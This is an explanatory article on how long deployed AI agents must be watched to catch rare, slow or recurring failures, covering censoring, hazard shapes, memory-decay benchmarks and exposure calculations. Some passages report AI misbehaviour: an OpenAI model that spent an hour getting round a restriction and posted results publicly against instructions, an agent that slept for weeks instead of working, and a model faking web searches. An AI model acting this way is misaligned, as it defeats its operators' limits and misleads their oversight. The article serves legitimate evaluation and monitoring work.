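# How long to observe deployed AI agents: observation windows and the detection of rare, recurring failures

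## What an observation window is and how it can hide a failure

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can act (read files, call other software, send messages) as well as answer questions. Many firms now leave agents running for weeks or months and watch them for part of that time to find out what goes wrong. The observation window is this period of watching, with a stated start and end. Its length and structure determine which failures can appear in the record. A failure that takes longer to develop than anyone watches may never be recorded, however carefully they watch. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and one aircraft provides an unusually clear example.

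### The Boeing 787 power fault

On 1 May 2015, an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took effect for every Boeing 787. According to the Federal Register (2015), each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. Four of these units serve the main generators on the engines. If a crew switched on all four at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together 248 days later, regardless of the phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, and the pilots might lose control of it.

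The FAA's text doesn't give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second runs out after 248.55 days, so that is probably the mechanism. If so, a unit works the same on day 247 as on day 1, and a test of 30, 100 or 240 days would not reveal the fault. An engineer who read the code, or who started the counter close to its limit, could have found the fault much sooner than someone who just switched the units on and waited. Boeing found it in the laboratory after eight months of continuous power, which its spokesman called "highly unusual" in Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015).

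Years of clean operation across the fleet gave almost no evidence about this fault. Boeing had delivered 258 of the aircraft since 2011, and its spokesman said that none had experienced the condition, according to the Agence France-Presse report in IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* (2015). But maintenance records showed that every aircraft in service had already been turned off and on again, which resets the counter to zero. If 258 aircraft each run for one day, they accumulate 258 aircraft-days, more than the fault takes to appear, but no counter has run for more than one day.

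The FAA's interim remedy relied on the same reset: operators had to cut the power at least every 120 days, which took one work-hour. The FAA did not require new software until *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). Routine restarts had protected the aircraft but also hidden the fault, and weekly restarts could do the same for an AI agent.

Two more 787 faults also depend on the time since power-on. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) concerns flight control modules that might all reset at once after 22 days, and the FAA's directive of the same title (2020) concerns a function that checks flight data for staleness and may stop working after 51 days. A team that kept a 787 powered for 30 days could have seen the 22-day fault, but it would have missed the other two and had no sign of them in its record.

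### Three agents in one window

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed agent as a "harness", meaning a language model together with the software that writes, stores and retrieves its memories of earlier work. The memory can change every day even if the model stays frozen, so the agent on day 60 is not quite the same as the one tested on day 1. They think developers still mostly evaluate long-lived agents as if they were new.

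An *episode* is one run of an agent, from the trigger or instruction that starts it until it stops. A deployed agent runs many episodes. *Exposure* is the total amount of operation observed, measured in agent-days, episodes or steps. Ten agents observed for three days and three agents observed for ten days both give 30 agent-days. A window in which nobody recorded a failure gives a *clean record*.

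The *hazard* is the chance of failure in the next unit of operation, given the agent's history so far. Ignoring its other faults, a 787 control unit under continuous power has a hazard of zero for about 248 days, and then it is certain to fail. An agent that fails on a rare kind of input has roughly the same hazard every day. The hazard falls over time if the failures come from a wrong setting that operators tend to correct in the first week, and it rises for an agent whose memory gets worse as it grows. *Gap time* is the time between two successive failures of the same agent.

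Suppose now that a firm watches its agents from 1 to 30 June, and that three of them have the following histories.

| Agent | In service from | Failures | What the June record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 June | 16 July | 30 days, no failure |
| B | 1 March | 20 April, 8 June, 24 July | 30 days, one failure |
| C | 10 April | 14 May (retired 20 May) | nothing |

Agent A runs for 45 days before it fails. The June record shows only that its waiting time is longer than 30 days. Statisticians call this *right censoring*, which means that the window ends before the event. A record with no failures consists entirely of censored histories, which are easy to misread as the histories of agents that do not fail.

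Agent B has gap times of 49 and 46 days, and neither gap falls entirely within the window. The firm stops watching 22 days after the failure on 8 June, so the gap that follows is right-censored too. The start of the window causes *left truncation*. B was already running when the window opened, so the firm's data omit its first three months, including the April failure.

Left truncation also explains why agent C is absent. C failed and was retired before June. The firm observes only the agents that lasted until June, and these may well be better than the full set it originally deployed. Old logs and start dates can partly correct the problem for B, but for C the firm would need to have kept a list of retired agents.

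### Three clocks

An observation window on an agent has a length in days, in episodes and in steps, and a fault may depend on any of the three.

**Steps within an episode.** Some failures depend on how long the agent has been working on a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) holds the models fixed and measures how success changes with the length of the task, whereas most earlier work reports one aggregate success rate over a fixed set of tasks. The amount of text the model has to take in usually grows with the number of steps, so a failure late in an episode can have either cause. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of the amount of text separately. Observation windows tend to be short when measured in steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that existing benchmarks cover episodes of minutes, and it leaves reliability over sessions of several hours or days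 as an open question. The 787 fault also depends on time within an episode, if one counts the stretch from power-on to power-off as an episode. The fleet had many episodes and some old aircraft, but no episode had lasted the 248 days needed to trigger the fault.

**Number of episodes.** An agent with a memory carries information from each episode to the next, so a fault may appear only in the fortieth episode, regardless of how long the episodes last. Detecting such a fault depends on how many episodes a single agent has completed. The total across all agents can be enormous even if each agent has completed only a handful.

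The **calendar age of the deployment** matters because an agent's circumstances change over time. The operator may replace the model or revise the instructions, a supplier may change a form, or the financial year may end. These changes can affect an agent that has run only twice as well as one that runs every hour.

An observation window can be long by one measure and short by another, and published examples show several combinations. Zhu and colleagues put agents through 50 to 200 sessions, which would take up to six and a half months at one session a day. This window is long in episodes but short in steps, since each session has only about 1,700 to 2,000 words. A program generates the sessions, so nobody has to wait months for them, but the only changes over calendar time are those the researchers scheduled, such as replacing the model that maintains the memory.

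Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead cover many people but few sessions from each. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to learn how people use the tool and not to look for failures. The window is large by most standards, but it averages 1.7 sessions per person, so anyone who searched it for a fault that builds up over a user's first twenty sessions would have very few histories to examine.

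A turn in Claude Code, the time Claude works before handing back to the user, is usually short too. The median is about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found in its earlier study of autonomy that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than that in January, so a fault that takes an hour of unbroken work to appear would have had little chance to do so.

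OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is probably the largest observation window of this kind that a company has described publicly. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in a run) over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. This is strong evidence that faults of that severity are rare if they strike runs at random, provided that the monitoring would have caught them. For faults that develop slowly, the strength of the evidence depends on how long individual runs were and whether agents carried memory from one run to the next, neither of which can be determined from the total number of trajectories.

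### 200 agents for 30 days

To compare the clocks, suppose a firm runs 200 agents, each of which handles the invoices of one group of suppliers. Each agent runs one episode a day and keeps its own memory from one day to the next. The firm starts all 200 on the same morning and watches them for 30 days. The exposure is 6,000 agent-days and 6,000 episodes.

For some faults, 6,000 agent-days is enough. If one day's batch in a thousand contains something that makes an agent fail, the firm will very likely see the failure, and probably more than once. But no agent in the record is more than 30 days old or has run more than 30 episodes. If every agent fails on its 45th day and every 45 days after that, the record will contain no failures. The firm could start another 1,000 agents on the same morning, multiply its exposure by six, and still see none. The record may also be limited on the step clock.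 If the episodes varied in length as Claude Code's turns did in January 2026, only about six of the 6,000 would last longer than 45 minutes.

The observation window affects whether anyone sees such a fault, whether anyone recognises it as recurring, and whether the firm estimates its rate correctly.

A failure is detected only if it happens inside the window and the monitoring flags it. *Monitor sensitivity* is the share of failures inside the window that the monitoring flags. A clean record can come from a short window or from a monitor that misses failures, and a longer window does little to fix the second problem. The two problems may occur together. Zhu and colleagues found that a well-formed reply can hide the fact that the memory no longer supplies the value in question, so a fault that takes months to develop may also escape a reviewer who reads replies one at a time.

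A *recurring failure* happens more than once in the same agent or deployment and has the same cause each time, so seeing it once is not enough to recognise it. In June, agent B fails once. An engineer restarts it and closes the ticket as a one-off, because the April failure lies outside the window and the July one hasn't happened yet. A *multi-episode pattern* is even harder to recognise, because it is a failure made up of several linked events in different episodes, none of which need be a failure on its own. Zhu and colleagues mention a personal planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. Each later meal plan looks sensible, and only someone who also has the episode in which the user lifted the restriction can tell that the plans are wrong.

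The estimated failure rate can be wrong even when the exposure is large and the monitor misses nothing. With all 200 agents starting together, the firm estimates a rate of zero for the 45-day fault. If it had staggered the start dates so that the agents' ages were spread evenly over the 45-day cycle when the window opened, about 133 of them would have failed once each during the 30 days. That gives the correct rate of one failure per 45 agent-days, from a window of the same length and the same 6,000 agent-days. Even then, no agent would fail twice, so the record would contain no complete gap between failures, and the firm would have to compare the failure dates with the agents' start dates to find the 45-day cycle. Real faults recur less regularly, and the gaps short enough to fit inside the window then give a biased picture of the rest.

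## Working out the time scale of the failure

Before the firm with the 200 invoice agents chooses a 30-day observation window, it should ask how the failure it fears depends on time. The published cases fit fairly well into five kinds, although a real fault may belong to more than one.

### Constant hazard

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that identified clients from incomplete details. When two clients' records were nearly identical, the system sometimes chose the wrong one with high confidence. The next step fetched the wrong profile, a later step applied risk rules to it, and every step passed its own checks. An invoice agent could confuse two suppliers with similar names in the same way. Pandey is a lone independent researcher and gives no failure counts, but the mechanism is plausible.

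If such cases arrive at random, the agent has the same hazard on day 300 as on day 1. With a chance *p* of failure in each episode, it gets through *n* episodes without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/1,000, half of all agents would fail within 693 episodes, and half of the survivors would fail within the next 693. The agents' ages make no difference, so the firm can add up exposure across agents. Observing 200 agents for 30 days gives it as much information as observing 6,000 agents for one day. It still needs to leave time at the end for failures to come to light. In Pandey's example, several days passed before odd patterns in later decisions revealed the mistake.

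### Hazard that rises as state accumulates

Zhu and colleagues designed the simulated sessions in their benchmark, AgingBench, to measure four ways an agent's memory degrades. In *compression*, the software rewrites the memory to keep it short and drops details that are needed later. In *interference*, the detail is still there, but the agent fails to find it among similar entries. *Revision* failures happen when a value changes and the agent keeps using an old one. *Maintenance* failures follow operations on the agent itself, such as replacing a model. Compression and interference get worse as the memory grows, whereas revision and maintenance failures are triggered by particular events.

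The results cover more than 400 runs, with ten memory systems and six models. The main runs have 50 sessions, and only the tests that increase the pressure on the memory have 200. A program plants all the facts during ordinary conversation in the first eight sessions, then asks about a fixed sample of them at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. It scores the answers against a key, so no language model judges them.

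| Mechanism | What AgingBench measures | Range across memory systems and models |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Share of planted facts missing from memory at session 50 | 0 to 97% |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory | 3 to 59 percentage points |
| Revision | Share of changed values for which the agent gives another version at session 50 | 4 to 87% |
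| Maintenance | Extra share of stored facts lost after a change of model | −21 to 64 percentage points |

The ranges are wide because they depend heavily on the design of the memory. Systems that keep every conversation lose no facts to compression, but they are prone to interference and often return outdated values. Systems that rewrite their notes tend to have less trouble with interference and outdated values, but they lose facts when they compress.

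With Claude Haiku 5.5 and a memory that repeatedly consolidates its contents, the agent answered about 91% of the fact questions correctly at session 8 and 8% at session 50. When the same model had the full history instead, it answered 97% correctly at session 50, with essentially no decline. An eight-day trial with one session a day would have made the two designs look similar.

One can sometimes calculate when a failure will start. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that searches its old conversations handles a changing value well until the value has more versions than one search returns. If a search returns ten entries and a supplier changes its price list every month, failures should start in about the eleventh month, long after a 30-day window has ended.

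AgingBench measures the share of wrong answers, which is not quite a hazard. An agent that needs an old fact once a month will fail less often than one that needs it every day, even if both have the same memory. The conversations are also artificial, and the results varied a lot between histories. For GPT-4o mini with a simple search memory, interference lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 19. A firm that followed a single agent for 50 sessions could easily get an unrepresentative result.

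Some memory failures can be detected without a long window. Systems that extract facts from conversations lose most of the information they lose when they first write it to memory. Zhu and colleagues also tested recall by requesting work that depended on a fact, such as an email to the user's gym, instead of asking for the fact directly. Accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. A better test can therefore reveal in the first week some failures that a weaker test would reveal only after months, or never.

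### Failures tied to a date or an outside event

Other failures have a hazard close to zero until a triggering event occurs. A longer window helps only because it is more likely to include that event.

A change of model is one such event. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory, and compared each run with a paired run that kept the original model. Memories that store conversations verbatim lost nothing. In one consolidating memory built by Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower with the replacement than without it. Even switching to a stronger model can increase the loss of facts in a memory that rewrites itself. The replacement helped in some of the other combinations. An observation window that closed at session 29 would have shown none of these effects.

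The event may also happen in another system. Pandey describes a decision service with a strict time limit. When traffic surged, its data sources slowed down, so the service skipped some of its inputs and switched to a simpler model to answer in time. Response times and error rates looked normal while the decisions got worse. Someone who observed the service for a month without a surge would have learned little about how it behaves during one.

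For failures of this kind, the sample size is the number of triggers observed, which can be tiny even in a window that looks long. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on eight tasks in which a simulated clock replays real news, markets and social media over periods of 14 days to two months. In one task, the agent looks after a trading account for 14 days and has 31 duties with deadlines. Of these, 29 follow trades and two follow margin calls (demands for more collateral), so the 14 days provide only two observations of how the agent handles margin calls. An agent that missed both but did everything else on time would still score 94%.

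The invoice firm's June window has the same weakness. Its only month end falls on the last day, so the firm stops watching before the agents handle the invoices that arrive just afterwards. If the firm's financial year ends in December, the window also misses the year end.

### Patterns spread over several episodes

A multi-episode pattern starts when one episode leaves something behind, such as a changed file or a mistaken note, and a later episode builds on it. Suppose a supplier bills quarterly, and an invoice agent accepts new bank details for that supplier from a fraudulent email in April, then pays the next invoice to that account in July. The July payment matches the details on file, so it looks correct by itself. The observation window has to span about three months of the same agent's work to include both events.

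*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) reports results from ChainSWE, a software repair benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 chains, drawn from 54 projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. Someone who examined those 318 attempts one at a time would probably conclude that the agent couldn't fix the bug, when the problem was in its earlier changes.

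These chains average three bugs, so a few episodes can be enough to form a damaging pattern. The pattern may still take a long time to develop if the episodes are far apart. To detect the pattern, the firm has to record every episode and recognize that they are connected.

Some patterns have no single starting point. Pandey describes a ranking system that gradually came to favour sensational items because people clicked on them, and each round of training on those clicks strengthened the preference. Clicks rose while retention and trust slowly fell, and nobody noticed for several weeks. The evidence was a trend across many recommendations, and different people monitored clicks and retention.

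### Slow departures within one very long run

Some agents keep a single run going for days or weeks, and their behaviour may drift from the original instruction over that time.

One ReLiveGym task asks for a daily digest of popular Reddit posts for 30 days. The agent could use a "sleep" tool to suspend itself for as long as it chose. In one run, an agent based on Claude Haiku worked normally for the first week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A seven-day observation window would have missed this failure. A monitor that only examines an agent's output would also have missed it, because the agent produced nothing for three weeks. The software kept the instruction available to the agent throughout the run, even when it discarded older history, so the agent had not lost its instructions.

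A simple software change, waking the agent on a fixed schedule, largely solved this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 42% on average when it chose its own sleeping times and 96% when the schedule woke it. A firm that knows its agents wake on a schedule can therefore worry less about this failure, although an agent may still do nothing when it wakes. In another ReLiveGym task, one agent did nothing at every trigger.

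The most important result for planning a window is probably how much identical agents differed. Jin and colleagues took the five strongest models on each task and divided the variation in their scores into parts due to the model, the way the software wakes the agent, the combination of the two, and differences between repeated runs with the same settings. The differences between repeated runs, which they call seed-to-seed variation, were the largest part on all eight tasks. Some of this variation is ordinary noise in individual decisions, which would average out over a longer task with more decisions. The rest comes from habits that persist through a run, such as sleeping too long or spending the budget too fast. A longer run doesn't average those out, so the firm has to watch several runs. Jin and colleagues had three to six runs per configuration, so they declined to rank individual combinations.

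Some persistent habits appear early. In a task about predicting which posts would become popular, agents tended to choose a sleeping interval at the start and keep it. One run checked every 12 hours, a bad choice that was detectable within days. It scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs that checked every six hours.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. During limited, monitored use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction and then published them on a public site.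 A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no violation.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. It paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the remaining cases low in severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

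OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it observed or how long they lasted, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its account. The risk can grow over a run even if the model doesn't change. If each attempt to get past a restriction has the same small chance of success, doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the risk.

### Whether the hazard within a run is constant

If the hazard is constant within a run, a firm can measure it in short runs and extrapolate to long ones. If the hazard rises during a run, this extrapolation underestimates the risk of failure in long runs.

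Much of the debate is about data from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI agents can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a person and reports an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard explains these data well. Longer tasks have more steps, any of which might end the attempt, so the success rate falls exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. Ord measures time by how long a person would need, so a half-life of ten hours doesn't mean that an agent tends to fail after running for ten hours.

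Later analyses used the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

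The change raises the success rate on tasks longer than the agent's 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. With κ = 0.7, an agent succeeds on 16% of tasks four times as long as the horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, it succeeds on 87%, compared with 93%. The drop on short tasks matters more to most firms, since they tend to give an agent work that it usually completes.

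These curves do not establish that agents become more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curves compare different tasks, and that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard on each task is constant. Ord had noted the same possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose half of a firm's agents have messy suppliers and a 50% chance of failing each month, while the rest have tidy suppliers and a 5% chance. In the first month, 27.5% of the agents fail. Most of those have messy suppliers, so the failure rate among the remaining agents drops to about 21% in the second month and 15% in the third, even though no agent has become more reliable. Telling the two explanations apart requires running the same task repeatedly, which keeps its difficulty fixed.

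METR also has few tasks that take a person 16 hours or longer, and it said in May 2026 that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks. The dispute over the curve's shape is therefore mostly about tasks that a person could finish in a day or two.

A more direct approach is to record the step at which each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for runs of up to 20 steps, recording when an agent first decides to make a "claim", which ends the episode. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance of a claim at each step given that the agent has reached that step, and treats runs without a claim by step 20 as right-censored. Its statistical model has a separate term for each step, so the hazard can rise, fall or do both.

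*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* concludes that the hazard rises, but the fall in accuracy it relies on could also occur under a constant hazard. The paper covers 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In long runs, average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which the paper interprets as an accelerating hazard. It also reports that agents rarely recover after an error, and this alone would make accuracy fall. If an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step, and gets every step after that wrong, its average accuracy in a 30-step run falls from 0.76 in the first ten steps to 0.27 in the last ten. In 28 of the paper's 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was the one expected under a constant hazard.

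The paper's better evidence for a rising hazard comes from a task in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every trial with two or four links, in 87% with eight, and in 13% with sixteen. If the hazard were constant, 87% at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen. The results are noisy, since the percentages suggest only about 15 trials for each length, and a smaller Qwen model did better with sixteen links than with four. Still, the drop from 87% to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance, and testing only up to four links would have found no failures in the larger model.

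The same study also gave agents the same operations with a shortened history, to separate the number of steps from the amount of text. Success fell faster with task length than it did with the full history. This suggests that time to failure should be measured in steps rather than text, although shortening the history also removed some of the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed. The paper's projections for real workloads are less trustworthy. The paper reports 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Perhaps the 42% is an average of separate predictions for very different models.

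The evidence doesn't point to a single shape for the hazard. A constant hazard is a reasonable first guess for short runs of a fixed task, but a firm shouldn't use it to predict behaviour in runs several times longer than any it has observed.

### Telling accumulated errors from a worsening agent

Long tasks would fail more often even if agents never got worse, because there are more opportunities for error. Peng and colleagues think that many benchmarks don't separate this compounding from real deterioration. In their example, an agent that makes four independent repairs, each with an 80% chance of success, should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. If it completes only 10%, compounding doesn't explain the gap between 41% and 10%.

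They propose to measure the gap with a *horizon residual*. The evaluator divides a long task into stages, starts the same agent at each stage from a correct state, and measures its success rates. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate for the whole task. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the rate observed in uninterrupted runs, here ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A residual near zero means compounding accounts for the failures, and a positive one means the agent does worse in the full run than its success rates on the separate stages would imply. The evaluator has to fix the stages and starting states in advance, because a different choice gives a different residual.

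The invoice firm could use the same calculation on a whole month. If a fresh agent handles a day's batch without failure 99.5% of the time, 86% of agents should get through 30 days without a failure. If only 60% do, the residual is 0.36. The firm would first need to check that the fresh agents had equally difficult batches, because harder invoices could also explain the residual. If the batches were equally difficult, the firm should suspect that something that accumulates over the month is making the agents worse, and it would have reason to watch for longer than 30 days.

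A positive residual doesn't identify the cause. Peng and colleagues suggest rerunning the task with one change, such as clearing the history at intervals, to see whether the gap closes. One can also calculate a residual for each stage, but the problem may have begun at an earlier stage than the one where the gap appears.

The estimate also needs many runs of the whole task. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 of the whole task, their approximate formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 around the estimate of 1.41. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the whole-task runs, only five of which succeed, so more trials of the repairs would barely narrow the interval.

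Several results suggest that performance deteriorates more than compounding alone would predict, but few compare the observed performance with such a prediction. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, in which agents score about 80% or more on software milestones attempted separately, while the best score in continuous work on the same code is 38%. Nobody has yet combined the separate scores into a prediction for the continuous work, so some of the gap may be due to compounding. ChainSWE provides stronger evidence because it compares performance on the same bugs with and without the agent's own earlier changes.

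*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. If the same errors were just accumulating, we would expect the mix of causes to stay about the same. But the researchers lengthened the tasks by inserting steps or combining several tasks into one. That gave the agents more to plan and remember, so the shift may partly reflect harder tasks.

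### From the kind of failure to the window

The table gives the shortest window that can reveal each kind of failure. The chance of detecting a failure also depends on the number of agents and the sensitivity of the monitor. A firm that doesn't know which kind it faces should plan for the most demanding kind it can't rule out.

| Kind of failure | Clock | Minimum window | Example for the invoice agents |
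|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Total episodes across all agents | No minimum per agent, but enough total exposure and some time for failures to come to light | 30 days may be enough |
| Hazard that rises with stored state | Episodes completed by one agent | Several agents followed beyond the point where the fault should start | Beyond day 45 for a fault that takes 45 daily episodes, and beyond day 90 to see it recur |
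| Date or outside event | Calendar, or number of triggers | A period that includes the trigger and its aftermath, and at least two triggers to see a recurrence | A month end and the following days, or up to a year for a year-end fault |
| Multi-episode pattern | Time between linked episodes of the same agent | From the first linked event to the last, with the records in between | Just over three months for a supplier that bills quarterly |
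| Departure within one long run | Steps or hours since the run began | Several complete runs, as long as the longest that the firm will allow in service | A full month-end batch if it takes the agent ten hours, even if most batches take minutes |

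## Calculating how much operation must be observed to catch a rare failure

If a failure has a constant hazard, a firm can calculate in advance how much total exposure it needs to observe. The calculations in this section don't apply to a hazard that changes with an agent's age.

### The chance of at least one detection

Let *r* be the rate of failure per agent-day, *E* the exposure in agent-days, and *s* the monitor sensitivity. The firm should expect *rE* failures and *srE* detections. If failures occur independently, the probability of no detection is 1 − *sr* for one agent-day and (1 − *sr*)^*E* for all *E* agent-days. When the rate is low, (1 − *sr*)^*E* is very close to exp(−*srE*), so the chance of at least one detection is about 1 − exp(−*srE*).

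The invoice firm has 6,000 agent-days. If a failure occurs once per 1,000 agent-days, a perfect monitor would be expected to detect six failures and would have a 99.8% chance of detecting at least one. A monitor that flags only half of all failures would be expected to detect three and would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. For a failure ten times rarer, even a perfect monitor would have only a 45% chance of detecting at least one.

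To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the firm needs *srE* = 3.0, since exp(−3.0) is about 0.05. The required exposure is 3/(*sr*). The chance of seeing a failure depends on sensitivity and exposure only through their product, so doubling the share of failures that the monitor catches raises it as much as doubling the observation time, and may well be cheaper.

### What a clean record rules out

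The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record. Setting exp(−*srE*) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 3/(*sE*). If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been below 5%. This is the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical trials in which no patient suffers the complication being studied. The rule assumes that the firm fixed the exposure in advance, because checking the data repeatedly requires different methods.

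For the invoice firm, 6,000 clean agent-days and a perfect monitor give an upper bound of one failure per 2,000 agent-days. A fleet of 5,000 agents runs for 1,825,000 agent-days a year, so the clean record is compatible with about 900 failures a year. If the monitor's sensitivity is 0.5, the bound doubles to one failure per 1,000 agent-days, or about 1,800 a year.

To show that the fleet will have fewer than ten such failures a year, the firm needs about 550,000 failure-free agent-days. Its 200 agents would take seven and a half years to accumulate them, whereas the full fleet would take 110 days.

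The firm also has to know its monitor's sensitivity, which it can't estimate from a clean record. Kaur recommends a positive control, a case known to be bad. The firm could plant 20 wrong payments and count how many its monitor flags. If all 20 are flagged, the firm can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 86% of such payments, although real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

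*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) uses the rule of three to plan a benchmark in which agents reconfigure a computer network that already carries other customers' services. Showing that an agent damages those services in less than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage per configuration. The paper's standard for real deployment is about one damaging run in 100,000, and showing that an agent meets it would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

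No agent damaged another customer's service in the pilot, but each configuration had only 20, six or four runs, depending on the task. With so few runs, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is more accurate than 3/*n*. It is 14% for 20 runs and 53% for four, so a configuration that caused no damage in four runs could still cause it about half the time.

A firm usually watches for many kinds of failure at once, which can weaken the bound. Suppose it lists 20 kinds, sees three of them in June, and wants an upper bound that holds for all the others. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives log(*M*/α)/*n* as a simple bound for *M* kinds, where α is the accepted chance of error. With 20 kinds and α = 0.05, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6, so the firm can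 only claim that each unseen kind occurs less than once per 1,000 agent-days. It can't reduce the correction by counting only the 17 kinds it didn't see, because it would be choosing them after looking at the data. If the record contains no failures of any kind, the correction is unnecessary, because the rule of three then bounds the combined rate of all kinds.

### Seeing a failure twice

Recognising that a failure recurs takes at least two detections. If μ = *srE* is the expected number of detections, the chance of two or more is 1 − (1 + μ)exp(−μ). This reaches 95% when μ is about 4.7, so the firm needs 58% more exposure than for a single detection. For a failure that occurs once per 1,000 agent-days, the firm needs about 4,700 agent-days with a perfect monitor and 9,500 with a sensitivity of 0.5. With the less sensitive monitor, the 6,000 agent-days in June give an 80% chance of detecting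 the failure at least twice.

The two detections will probably come from different agents, because the chance that any of the 200 agents fails twice within the 30 days is about 8%. Engineers who keep a separate list of tickets for each agent are therefore likely to close both as one-offs.

Two detections may not be enough if the failure is unfamiliar. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an automated audit at OpenAI that searches ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. Under these assumptions, a behaviour must have about 20 expected occurrences in the sample, or about one in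 35,000 conversations. If there had been only one kind to look for and a single occurrence had been enough, the threshold would have been about one in 230,000.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the traffic of GPT-5.4. How reliable this result is depends on the assumption about ten occurrences, for which Williams and colleagues have only limited evidence. In an earlier misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have caught this before release, but it was relatively common.

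### Failures that cluster

The calculations so far assume that every agent-day has the same, independent chance of failure. Real failures may be concentrated in a few agents, for example those whose suppliers use an unusual invoice format. The next table compares three patterns of failure that all average one failure per 1,000 agent-days, and gives the chance that the firm sees no failures even with a perfect monitor.

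| How the failures are spread | Clean record from 200 agents for 30 days | Clean record from 6,000 agents for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all agents | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1% of agents fail once every ten days on average | 15% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% of agents fail every day | 82% | 0.25% |

In the last row, the firm will most likely see nothing in June, because its 200 agents probably don't include an affected one. It could watch the same 200 for a year and still see nothing. For failures of this kind, it should watch more agents, even if it has to watch each for less time. But once the firm has found an affected agent, clustering makes the failure easier to recognise as recurring, because an agent that fails every ten days on average has an 80% chance of failing at least twice in a 30-day window.

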